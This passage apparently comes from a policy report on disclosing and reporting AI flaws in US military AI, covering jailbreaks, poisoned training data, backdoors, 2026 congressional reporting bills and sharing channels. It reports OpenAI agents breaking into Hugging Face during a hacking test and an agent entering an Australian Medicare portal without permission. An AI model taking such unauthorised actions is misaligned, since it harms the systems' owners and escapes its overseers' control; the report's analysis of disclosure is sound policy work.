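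An unreliable attack can therefore go through ordinary disclosure. But this was an easy case because half of all attempts succeeded, part of the problem was in ordinary software, and OpenAI ran the product itself.

CVE now also covers many of the programs used with AI models. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added flaws in Ray and MLflow, which developers use to run and keep track of AI training, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, gives CVE numbers for both. Because the catalogue was designed for programs like these, the two entries are little evidence of how it would handle a backdoor in a model's weights.

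Britain has also started from existing practice. Its National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute used the centre's disclosure toolkit to write principles for programmes that accept or reward reports of jailbreaks, *Professional Security* reported. In July 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published joint advice on running a disclosure programme. According to *Policy Pulse*, the advice includes model wording for a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

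Companies are taking part too. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* counts 1,121 customer programmes that covered AI or received a valid AI report in the year to June 2025, up 270 percent. HackerOne makes its money from running such programmes, and the count includes those that received only one AI report.

#### Which answer holds up

The disagreement between Musser and colleagues and Bieringer and colleagues depends largely on whether a report leads to a useful fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that researchers mainly lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of the published defences they attacked.

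A developer can block one jailbreak and soon face a variation of it, because the underlying weakness remains. Each report is still useful because it helps the developer stop an attack that currently works, but the developer should not treat the problem as solved, as they could after fixing a flaw in a search box.

Adapting software vulnerability disclosure to AI will not necessarily fail. Much of what Bieringer and colleagues recommend, such as version numbers, lists of components and private reporting, already exists for software or would extend existing practice. Their paper also does not test the new methods. Reporting harmful inputs in batches might suit the developer of a public chatbot, but a brigade cannot wait for the next batch to learn that its tool leaves out reports. A single body that held every report about military AI would also be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence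 service.

They are more convincing about what a report should contain. The CAISI case went smoothly partly because the finder had the skill to show how the attack worked and how often it succeeded. A soldier who notices a bad summary can't do that, but can pass on the tool's version number, the time and the reports it summarised, if the tool records them.

The plan by Cattell and colleagues for reporting AI flaws fills a gap left by CVE, which requires a weakness that someone can exploit and so excludes accuracy failures without an attacker. The plan's weak point is that the developer writes the model card. They mention that the French developer Mistral has a sparse card for a base model, which effectively excludes many flaws from reporting. A military supplier could similarly exclude failures in snow by writing "not tested in snow". The Army could prevent this by judging reports against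 its own requirements, for which it would need a panel with security clearances. The plan's rule that a model's scope should expand to cover common uses would also help, since soldiers often use tools in ways their developers did not plan.

For military AI, it makes sense to keep the existing channels for receiving and passing on reports, but to ask for more information in each report and accept reports of dangerous failures even if no attacker is involved. With a second complete system, a soldier or a small contractor would have to decide whether a problem was an attack before knowing where to report it.

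### Three hard examples

The table gives a classification for three problems that fit the ordinary process badly.

| Problem | What it is | When it becomes an AI incident | Whom to tell first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target classifier fails in snow | A bug, and a vulnerability if an adversary could use it | When it causes a serious error in use | The units that use it |
| A jailbreak works one time in fifty | A vulnerability | When someone uses it against a working system | The developer |
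| Someone has poisoned a dataset that nobody has used | A tampered product, but not yet an AI vulnerability | When a developer trains a model on it and the poison takes effect | The supplier and everyone who has a copy |

#### The classifier in snow

Suppose the classifier misses 5 percent of enemy trucks in clear weather and 40 percent in snow. This is a bug if the Army bought it for use in northern Europe, even if the developer's model card excludes snow. If the Army bought it for the desert, the failure in snow is a known limit, and using it in Norway would be the Army's mistake.

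An AI system's failure in snow is a security matter even though no adversary can make it snow, because an adversary who learns about the weakness can wait for snow before moving its trucks. Musser and colleagues define vulnerability in a way that explicitly allows for environmental changes as a cause. The Army should therefore keep the failure rate secret even though nobody has attacked the system.

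The units should be told first because they can protect themselves the same day by having people check the images whenever it snows. The programme office and the developer should be told next and given the images and the results, followed by any other customer with the same model. Retraining may take months, and the developer may have to ask its data supplier for more pictures of trucks in snow. A CVE number would achieve little here, and the adversary would learn from it to move trucks when it snows.

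#### The unreliable jailbreak

If a jailbreak works on 2 percent of attempts, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 67 percent chance of never seeing it work (0.98²⁰), and might reject the report. The developer would need 149 attempts to be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one success. The finder should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the successes, for example 10 successes in 500 attempts. After a fix, 149 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below 2 percent.

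An attacker with a script can make 149 jailbreak attempts on a public model in minutes, unless the developer notices and closes the account. A jailbreak is a vulnerability as soon as it works, but a researcher's test of it on a public model is not an incident.

Other developers should be told about a jailbreak privately after the model's developer, because it may also work on their models. *Policy Pulse* describes jailbreaks that unlock everything a model is supposed to refuse as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Military offices with a frozen copy of the model, and companies that have built products on open weights, also need a warning, since the developer cannot change their copies. How urgently they should act depends on the tool. A jailbreak matters little in a tool that only summarises reports its users may already read, but it matters a lot in one that relies on refusals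 to stop users from seeing other units' plans.

#### The unused poisoned dataset

No AI system has been trained on the supplier's poisoned dataset, so none is vulnerable yet. Whether the poisoning legally counts as an incident depends on how the malicious data got in. It is an ordinary security incident if an intruder altered the supplier's files. But if the supplier copied a web page that someone had planted, nobody broke into anything, and the supplier has a faulty product.

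As Kalka explains, contractors must report a cyber incident to the Department within 72 hours if it affects covered defence information, a system that handles that information, or their ability to perform operationally critical functions. A company that holds only public photographs might not have to report an intrusion, even if the intruder relabelled half of them.

A supplier whose data has been poisoned should tell its customers quickly. The problem is easiest to fix before developers train on the data, because they can simply delete it. The usual 90-day delay in disclosure protects users while the maker prepares a patch, but there is little reason to wait when the data can be deleted immediately.

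The supplier should publish the names and digital fingerprints of the bad files so that people who obtained a copy second-hand can also check for them. If the supplier knows the trigger phrase, it should tell developers privately and leave the phrase out of the public notice until every known recipient has replied. This is because a recipient may have trained a model on the data without telling anyone, and that model would have a working backdoor.

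## Proposals to make AI contractors report incidents

A supplier that finds poisoned data in its files ought to warn everyone who has a copy, but it may have no legal duty to tell the Department of Defense. Disclosure programmes for software flaws are voluntary, but American defence contractors must report some cyber incidents within 72 hours. In 2026, members of Congress made two proposals for similar reports about AI, one concerning the Department's own AI systems and the other the companies that supply its most capable models.

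### The existing 72-hour duty

DFARS 252.204-7012, the contract clause that requires contractors to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), also requires them to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours. It defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise an information system or the information on it, or that could harm either. Contractors must report an incident if it affects covered defence information (mostly CUI connected with a contract), an unclassified system that holds such information, or work the contract marks as operationally critical. Other rules cover contractors' classified systems.

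Suppose a thief uses a stolen password to copy a drawing from the machine shop that makes aircraft brackets. The shop must report the break-in within three days of discovering it. It must also look for other compromised files, send any malicious software it isolates to the DoD Cyber Crime Center, and keep images of the affected disks for at least 90 days so that the Department can examine them. If the shop is a subcontractor, it reports directly to the Department and gives the report's number to the company that hired it.

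The rule suits a stolen drawing because the thief acted through the shop's network and the drawing is covered information. Many AI failures lack at least one of these features:

- A developer collects a planted web page and its model learns a backdoor, although nobody entered the developer's network.
- A thief copies a commercial model's weights from training computers that hold no covered information.
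- A target classifier misses trucks in snow, with no attacker involved.
- An instruction hidden in a news story misleads the brigade's summary tool, while the contractor's own systems are unaffected.

Like CMMC, the clause does not apply to contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, so a company that sells the military its ordinary chatbot may not have a duty to report incidents. A contract can include its own notice terms, but then what the Department learns depends on what each contracting officer thought to ask for.

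### Two proposals from 2026

On 27 May 2026 a subcommittee released its draft for the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Section 1501 would create a single programme to collect and analyse reports about AI systems across the Department of Defense. An official chosen by the Secretary of Defense would run it and decide whether each problem needs a response across the Department, within one programme or locally.

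If a problem affected the whole Department, the Secretary would have to require a written plan to correct it. The system could stay in use only after someone confirmed that any safeguards in the plan were in place. This could stop the Army from using a model with a known backdoor while its developer worked on a fix.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, S. 4656, in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. Most of the bill concerns how the Department may use AI, including limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Section 5 would require suppliers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to report security incidents and worrying behaviour.

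| | Existing clause | House draft | Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Contractors and subcontractors with covered information or operationally critical work | Unclear | Companies that develop or provide a frontier model to the Department |
| What they report | Cyber incidents | Harmful failures, near misses and vulnerabilities in the Department's AI systems | Theft, intrusion, tampering, vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour |
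| Deadline | 72 hours | "Prompt" | 72 hours or 7 days, with no deadline for the catch-all category |
| Who receives the report | The Department | An official chosen by the Secretary | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Protection for whoever reports | The report alone does not prove poor security | No retaliation by the Department because of the report alone | None |

### What each proposal counts

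The House draft defines a covered AI incident as one in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside approved limits or materially degrades a mission's performance. It also covers near misses, in which the system's behaviour could foreseeably have caused significant harm. If the brigade's tool left out an ambush warning, the omission would count as a covered incident even if the commander sent no patrol that day.

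A covered AI vulnerability is an exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" in an AI system or a related component that could, for example, compromise the system or cause unintended behaviour. A soldier could therefore report that a classifier misses trucks in snow without first working out whether an adversary was involved.

All four parts of the incident definition cover only what the AI system does, so the theft of a model's weights would not be an incident. The weakness the thief used might count as a vulnerability, but officials who read a report on it might not learn that someone had already exploited it.

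The Gillibrand bill lists thefts and intrusions directly, as the table shows.

| What a supplier would report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by a model itself | 72 hours |
| Attempts by a foreign adversary to reach sensitive AI information or systems | 72 hours |
| A supply-chain compromise that could reasonably affect the model or system the Department receives | 72 hours |
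| Poisoning or unauthorised changes to training data, saved versions of a model, standing instructions, safety filters or the update process | 72 hours |
| A material vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls | 7 days |
| Materially concerning behaviour that the company has not already disclosed | 7 days |
| Anything else the Secretary decides is necessary to report | None |

The longer deadline for vulnerabilities and behaviour makes sense because a developer may need several days of tests to tell a real weakness from an ordinary mistake. In its first report, the company need only include what it knows at the time, but it must send updates as it learns more. The updates matter because early accounts of a breach are often wrong, as LiteLLM's were in October 2026.

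Some flaws would fall under both deadlines. If an engineer discovers that an outsider could copy a model's weights, the company has found a material vulnerability, which it would have to report within 7 days. But the category for theft of weights, which has a 72-hour deadline, also includes credible evidence of material vulnerabilities related to theft, so a careful company would report the flaw within 72 hours.

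It is also unclear when the 7 days begin. They run from the discovery of a "behavior" that the Department's guidance specifies or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. A backdoor that nobody has triggered has not produced any behaviour, so a company that found one by inspecting the weights could argue that the 7 days had not begun, although the drafters can hardly have intended this.

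The catch-all category has no deadline of its own, and a company could not know that an incident fell into it until the Secretary decided that it did. The bill requires the Secretary to issue guidance on reporting procedures and timelines, and that guidance could easily close the gap by setting a deadline that starts when the Department notifies the company.

### Who would have to report

Under the House draft, the Secretary must "require prompt reporting" of every covered incident and vulnerability. The draft does not specify who must report. It mentions contractors and subcontractors "at any tier" only in the part on protected disclosures, which allows them to report in good faith.

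One reading of the section is that the Department's own staff must report and contractors can choose to. The Secretary could also read it as permission to put a reporting duty in contracts. This matters because the company often knows about a fault first. If a developer discovers that someone poisoned its training data, the brigade may have seen nothing unusual, and on the narrower reading the developer would not have to report it.

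The Gillibrand bill is much clearer about the duty but applies it to far fewer companies. A model counts as a frontier model only if the Secretary designates it as having significant national security relevance because of its scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse. The Secretary must consult the Department's AI chief and, where appropriate, the Secretary of Commerce. The definition sets no deadline for designating models, and if the Secretary designated none, the duty would apply to no one.

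A reporting duty limited to suppliers of frontier models would probably cover OpenAI and Google. It would not cover a company that labels drone footage for Maven or one that makes a small vehicle detector, unless that company also supplied a frontier model. If an intruder changed the labels in the footage, the duty would not require the labelling company to tell the Department. The existing clause reaches further down the supply chain, because contractors must pass it on to subcontractors that handle covered information.

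The bill is less clear about developers that sell through another company. When Palantir hosted Claude for the Department, Palantir provided the model and Anthropic had developed it. The bill covers a company that "develops or provides" a frontier model to the Department under a contract, but section 5 does not expressly require a prime contractor to pass the reporting duty on. A developer without its own contract could therefore argue that only the company selling its model had to report. That company might not know about a break-in at the developer.

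Where the duty applies, it covers any AI model or system that the company developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted or provided. Most of the categories are not limited to models the military uses, so theft of a purely civilian model would count. This makes sense because an attack on a civilian version may also work on the military one.

### Where the reports would go

Reports under the Gillibrand bill would go to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Secretary would then pass each one to the contracting officer and five other named recipients, including CDAO, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and the head of US Cyber Command. The Secretary would also have to notify the armed services committees of both chambers within 7 days of receiving a first report.

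Wide distribution helps if several programmes use the same model. The contracting officer for the brigade's tool may not know that another unit's translation program depends on it, but CDAO might. However, many people would learn about a flaw before anyone had fixed it. The notice to Congress must describe the actual or suspected means of attack, if the Department knows them. The bill requires the Secretary to protect classified information, trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities, but lets him decide how.

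The House draft makes one official responsible for receiving reports and issuing warnings. Congress would get a yearly report from 2027 to 2031, with an unclassified part that includes the number of incident reports and the main trends. A yearly report is too slow to help with a particular theft, but it would give the public its first official count of failures in military AI.

The House draft is also better at securing evidence, because it calls for a way to get timely access to logs, system data and information about the model. Under the Gillibrand bill, the company would describe what happened in some detail, including whether anyone altered the weights or training data, but section 5 does not require it to preserve either. Under the existing clause, the machine shop must keep an image of its disks for 90 days. A similar rule for an AI supplier could cover the exact weights, the standing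 instructions and the logs from the time of the failure.

Another part of the House draft would require a registry of model versions on the Department's main AI platforms, which would make such records easier to match with systems in use. It also sets a goal of putting new models on those platforms within 30 days of their public release. At that speed, developers and outside researchers would often discover serious faults only after soldiers had started using a model, so the Department would depend more on prompt reports.

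### Two incidents with OpenAI's agents

Two events in 2026 show how the rules might work in practice. Both involved a company that supplies AI to the Department but no attack on a military system.

#### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

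OpenAI probably had no duty to report the break-in under the existing clause. It was a cyber incident in the ordinary sense, but it affected another company's computers, and there is no public evidence that it affected covered defence information or an OpenAI system that holds such information. Hugging Face would have had a duty to report only if it held covered information or did operationally critical work under a contract containing the clause.

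The break-in would also fall outside the House draft's definition of an incident, because the draft concerns AI systems within the Department. If the Department was using the same model, the break-in might have revealed a vulnerability in its copy, since the draft's definition of a vulnerability includes systemic issues that could result in unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI would have known most about the vulnerability, but the draft does not clearly require the company to tell anyone.

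The Gillibrand bill fits the incident much better, assuming the Secretary had designated a model that OpenAI supplies. Its examples of concerning behaviour include "unauthorized autonomous action" and a materially increased capability for cyber offence. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it would have had to report it by 27 July, and the Secretary would have had to notify Congress by 3 August at the latest.

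The deadline might even have been 23 July. The 72-hour category includes cases in which a model autonomously tries to gain unauthorised access to systems that contain model weights, and storing weights is a large part of what Hugging Face does. But many of those weights are public, and the drafters probably meant a model that tries to steal its own developer's weights or another company's secret ones. The Department would need to settle in its guidance whether breaking into a public model repository counts.

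OpenAI's technical report of 26 August came 37 days after the company made the discovery, well after either deadline would have passed. OpenAI may have told officials privately before then, but under the bill the Department would not have had to rely on the company choosing to do so.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its agents were responsible. No reporting deadline would have shortened that delay, because all the deadlines run from discovery. A company that checks its agents' logs once a month can comply and still report an incident a month after it happened. The Department would have to require monitoring separately.

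#### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. The incident did not involve a military contract, so it is a useful test of what the rules cover.

The existing clause does not apply to this case, because the portal was neither OpenAI's system nor a place where OpenAI kept covered defence information. The House draft would not treat the case as an incident either, though, like the Hugging Face case, it might reveal a vulnerability in a model the Department uses.

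The Gillibrand bill could require OpenAI to report an agent that entered a government portal without permission, even if the military had no contract for that agent. OpenAI would need a contract to supply a designated frontier model, but its duty to report would then extend to its other AI systems. Entering the portal without permission is unauthorised autonomous action, and the behaviour would also have to be materially concerning. Access to a single test page might not be, but access to patients' records almost certainly would.

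OpenAI would have missed the 7-day deadline, because it reported the access 10 to 40 days after learning of it, depending on when in August it found out.

The bill would require a company to report only behaviour that it has not previously disclosed to the Department. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in in July, it could argue that it did not have to report a later one, because the Department already knew its agents sometimes entered systems without permission. This would defeat much of the rule's purpose, since a repeat of the same behaviour suggests that the first fix failed. The exception should therefore apply only to events the company has already reported, not to later events of the same kind.

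A report under the bill would have gone to the US Department of Defense, which could have checked whether it was using a similar agent. Section 5 would not have required anyone to tell Australia. That limit is reasonable for a clause in an American defence contract, but it means the bill would not replace a duty to notify the victim.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

#### Broad definitions

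The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), calls the House definitions "incredibly broad" and points out that they cover not only cyber incidents but also other harms that the draft does not define. Wiley advises government contractors, who would bear much of the cost, but the draft's wording supports its complaint.

About half a million people in the Department seem to use generative AI nearly every day. If each encountered one reportable failure in every 1,000 days of use, a rate invented for illustration, the reporting programme would receive about 500 reports a day. The Department's disclosure programme for contractors received 231 in all of 2025. At that volume of 500 a day, an official could easily miss a report about a poisoned model.

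Sorting reports by the level of response would help, and a large number of minor reports can reveal a pattern that no single report shows. If forty soldiers in different units report that a tool drops the last line of scanned pages, the official can see that they have found the same bug. But somebody still has to read all the reports. Congress could reduce their number by adding a threshold. The draft already requires a loss of performance to be "material" and the harm in a near miss to be "significant", but it counts any unintended harm and any operation outside approved limits. Requiring these to be significant too would remove many trivial cases.

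The Gillibrand bill has a similar problem with foreign adversaries, because it covers every attempt they make to reach sensitive AI information or systems. A large AI company may receive fraudulent emails from foreign intelligence services every week, most of which its filters block. The company often cannot tell within 72 hours whether a government or a criminal sent an email. The guidance could limit reports to attempts that got past the company's defences or that clearly targeted model weights or military work. The Department would lose little, because it learns almost nothing from blocked emails of a familiar kind.

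#### Weak protection for those who report

A company may fear losing its contract if it reports an incident. The House draft would bar the Department from retaliating against a person who reports in good faith, but only when the retaliation is "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley thinks this may protect contractors less than they hope. A contracting officer could say that a decision to end the contract was based on the fault itself, or on the report and an old complaint about late delivery.

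Giving companies complete immunity for reporting would also be a mistake, because a developer that had ignored its own security staff for years could protect its contract by reporting an incident the day before an inspection. Under the Department's existing purchasing rules, a cyber incident report does not by itself show that a contractor failed to provide adequate security, but the Department can still investigate. Congress could strengthen that rule for AI by barring the use of a prompt, honest report as evidence against the company, while leaving the Department free to act on what it finds by other means.

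The House protection also restrains only the Department. A subcontractor that reports a fault in a prime contractor's product could lose that contractor's next order, and the draft offers it no remedy. Existing law, in section 4701 of Title 10, protects employees of contractors and subcontractors who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but it does not protect a small company from losing a customer. A confidential channel would help, though the prime contractor might guess who reported a fault if only two companies could have known about it.

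Section 5 of the Gillibrand bill protects information but does not ban retaliation. That omission matters more after the dispute with Anthropic, because the reports would go to Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo against the company cited possible hidden backdoors in its model. A company on poor terms with the Department would have to report any real backdoor it found to his office within a week.

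Companies would still have strong reasons to comply. A company that hid an incident would breach its contract, and if it kept billing the Department, it might face a claim under the False Claims Act. But fear of losing the contract could make a company slower to investigate, and neither the Department nor a court could easily establish that the delay was deliberate.

#### Duplicate reports

If both proposals became law and an intruder stole CUI and model weights from the same developer, the theft could trigger three reports: one under the existing clause, one to the House programme and one to Michael's office. The Gillibrand bill expressly leaves other reporting duties in place. A company would state on the bill's report form whether it had told another agency, but having done so would not excuse it from reporting again.

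Several companies could also report the same event. If attackers altered a shared program such as LiteLLM, every frontier supplier that used it might have to report a supply-chain compromise. These reports are useful because together they show how far the malicious code spread. It is much less useful for one company to report the same theft three times, and a single form that the Department forwards to each office would prevent most of this duplication. This would be a small change, since the bill already requires the Secretary to forward reports.

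#### Unfinished models

Wiley also suggests that developers may hesitate to show the government unfinished models if early faults become reportable. That would be a loss, because the Army found serious weaknesses in the NGC2 prototype by looking at it early, when the company could fix them before soldiers depended on the system.

The objection is stronger against the House draft than against the Gillibrand bill. The House draft covers faults that arise from the development and testing of the Department's AI systems, so a developer could avoid reports by not sharing its unfinished model with the Department. The Gillibrand bill covers everything a frontier supplier develops, whether or not the Department has seen it. A supplier would therefore have less reason to withhold an unfinished model, but it would have more models to report on.

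Neither rule needs to treat every failed test as an incident. A developer that tests a prototype on 10,000 images in fog should expect many misses. Congress or the Department could exempt expected failures in controlled tests, unless the same fault exists in a version already in use or someone has tampered with the model. The developer could then show its unfinished work without filing a report for every bad result, and the brigade would still hear about a fault in its own tool.

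#### What a better rule would take from each

The replies justify a duty to report, but both texts need changes before they become law. The best law would combine the Gillibrand bill's named duties and fixed deadlines with the House draft's protected channel and its coverage of failures that no attacker caused. A labelling company or a maker of small detectors could have a narrower duty than OpenAI, limited to tampering and serious faults that affect a military product. That would extend reporting to small suppliers without requiring a twenty-person firm to report every suspicious email.

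### What happened in Congress

Neither proposal had become law by mid-November 2026, though the House programme got further. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported that the committee approved its version of the defence bill, including the programme, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June. The committee's text of 15 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists the programme as section 1502. A separate section concerns vulnerability disclosure policies for federal contractors.

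The full House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Members adopted other changes during two days of debate, so the committee's text may not match what the House approved on AI reporting.

Gillibrand's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which voted 18 to 9 on 12 June to advance its own defence bill (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). It is unclear whether the committee adopted any part of her reporting clause. The committee's text would create a repository of data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That resembles the House programme more than Gillibrand's duty on suppliers, because a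 repository does not by itself require companies to submit reports.

The same Senate text would make the Department's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Reports of failures are less useful if the Department has too few testers to reproduce them.

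On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026). By 6 October the two chambers were working to reconcile their versions (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). In mid-November Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expected the defence policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

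Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Before then, negotiators could still put the House programme, the Senate repository or parts of Gillibrand's clause into the final act. Otherwise, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers following the November elections. Until a new law passes, the 72-hour clause remains the main reporting duty for defence contractors, and a supplier that discovers a backdoor in its model may be free to decide whether to tell the Department.

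## Sharing failure information and raising awareness among contractors

Suppose a company that labels drone footage finds that someone has altered 300 of its images. It can report this upward to the Department of Defense, or share it sideways with other labelling companies so they can check their own files. Both depend on awareness, which means that an employee has to notice the wrong labels, suspect that they are more than a mistake and know whom to tell.

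The 72-hour clause and the reporting bills of 2026 are about informing the government, and those reports don't automatically reach other contractors. An official who receives a report may be unable to pass it on, because it contains a company's secrets or would show an adversary which attack worked. A company that joins sharing groups may still have nothing to contribute if its staff treat each odd result as an ordinary error.

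### Why companies keep failures to themselves

A written account of a failure can be used as evidence in a customer's lawsuit or a False Claims Act case. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US immigration agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies have little detail about how the government would protect them if they voluntarily reported a vulnerability. They may be most reluctant to report one that has no fix yet, as is often the case with a poisoned model.

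Trade secrets are another obstacle. A useful failure report describes a model's training data, its training method and the inputs that make it fail, all of which a competitor would want to know. The information may also belong to someone else. If the altered images came from military drones, the labelling company needs the government's permission to share them.

Classification rules out some sharing. If a targeting model on a secret network misses trucks in snow, its developer cannot tell a small company without cleared staff, even if that company is building a detector from the same open model. Secrecy can also stop the government from warning contractors. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has planted files in a dataset but be unable to tell the supplier without revealing how it knows.

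Managers also worry about embarrassment. Two companies may have had equally serious break-ins, but a contracting officer will remember the one that admitted it.

Even a company with none of these worries has a reason to let others do the reporting. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 companies each discover one serious AI failure a year. Each report costs $50,000 in staff time and legal advice, and saves every other company $10,000. If all 20 share, each company saves $190,000 from the other 19 reports and comes out $140,000 ahead after paying for its own. A company that keeps quiet while the others share comes out $190,000 ahead. If they all keep quiet, no company gains anything. The same temptation exists whenever a company pays for its own report and others get the benefit.

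Legal protection and anonymity reduce the risk of lawsuits and embarrassment, but they don't address free riding. A sharing group could admit only companies that contribute, although this would shut out small suppliers that need the warnings. Making reports cheaper is more promising, because if a report cost $500 instead of $50,000, a company would save almost nothing by not reporting.

### Channels for AI incidents

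CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which companies and government offices plan for attacks and share information about them. According to CISA, the collaborative brought together more than 50 AI experts in June 2024 for a four-hour simulation of an attack on an AI system. Scale AI hosted a second exercise that autumn, about an incident affecting financial companies. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* reports that these exercises inspired much of the playbook that CISA published in January 2025. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the playbook, and all five have supplied the Department of Defense.

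CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) lists what companies should send when they find an attack on an AI system or a vulnerability in one. The list includes the model's name, version and source, the prompt that caused the failure, the model's response and any outside systems the model could reach. It also includes the source of the data and the company's confidence that the activity was malicious. These items cover much of what Bieringer and colleagues wanted reports to contain.

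CISA checks each report, removes identifying details, adds what it knows from other sources and decides whom to warn. The sender can restrict distribution with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose colour labels range from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

The playbook is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity. It excludes "AI safety topics", including risks to human life, which companies are to handle through their own procedures. A vehicle detector that endangers troops because it fails in snow would therefore probably fall outside it. CISA does not appear to have published how many AI reports it has received, so outsiders cannot judge how well the playbook has worked.

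The playbook's success depends partly on personal trust. Eric Wenger of Cisco, another contributor, told Axios that the exercises let companies look officials "in the eye" and understand how they would use the information. The playbook came out days before a change of administration, when CISA's director and other senior officials were about to leave. Scale AI's head of security said his company would keep sharing information even if the new administration dismantled the programme.

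The MITRE Corporation, which manages the CVE catalogue, opened its own AI incident-sharing service in October 2024 with more than a dozen organisations, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Anyone can submit an incident. MITRE shares anonymised reports with members and considers submitters for membership, which gives companies a modest reason to contribute. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. CISA asks companies in its checklist to cite ATLAS where possible, so that they describe the same attack in the same words.

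The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modelled on the centres through which banks, power companies and other industries warn each other about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the centre and could not say when it would be finished (Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). The centre does not appear to have opened since.

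Andersen wanted to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry's own efforts, CyberScoop reported. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing centre, went further in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which argues for using the centres that already exist. Their members know each other, and a new centre would take years to build the same trust. But a bank's fraud detector and a drone's camera may use the same open model, and a warning that stays within the banking centre would not reach the drone maker. Existing centres could handle reports of AI failures if they agreed to share them with each other.

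### Channels for defence contractors

The DoD Cyber Crime Center has exchanged threat information with contractors since 2008. A member company sends the centre signs of an attack, such as a suspicious file or web address. Analysts examine them, compare them with other reports and send members a warning that does not name the company that reported them. Membership was once limited to companies with security clearances, but since April 2024 any contractor whose own systems handle covered defence information can apply.

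This exchange would work well for malicious code hidden in a model file, which the analysts can analyse like any other malware. It is less suited to mislabelled images, because a wrong label contains no code to examine or web address to block. A labelling company that holds only public photographs would probably not qualify for membership.

The National Security Agency set up its AI Security Center in 2023, within the unit that works with defence contractors. The centre mostly publishes advice, written with other American agencies and allied governments. A 2024 guide covers the secure deployment of AI systems, and a 2025 guide covers the data used to train and run them. The 2025 guide recommends recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes, which would have helped the labelling company notice its 300 altered images. Such advice does not alert contractors to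 particular failures. The centre may share that news with cleared contractors in private, but the public cannot tell how often.

### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 as an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. It mainly handles ordinary software flaws that people find with AI, rather than flaws in AI itself. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* traces it to an executive order of 2 June and lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of Defense as the agencies behind it. Participation is voluntary, and the Treasury's statements suggest an early focus on banks.

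AI models have made it much easier to find flaws, and many people may find the same one. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse removes duplicate reports and checks whether the remaining flaws are real. Valid reports then go into VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Government and industry engineers are supposed to decide which flaws to fix first, according to an official cited in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

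When Gold Eagle launched, the White House would not name the participating companies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified who would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

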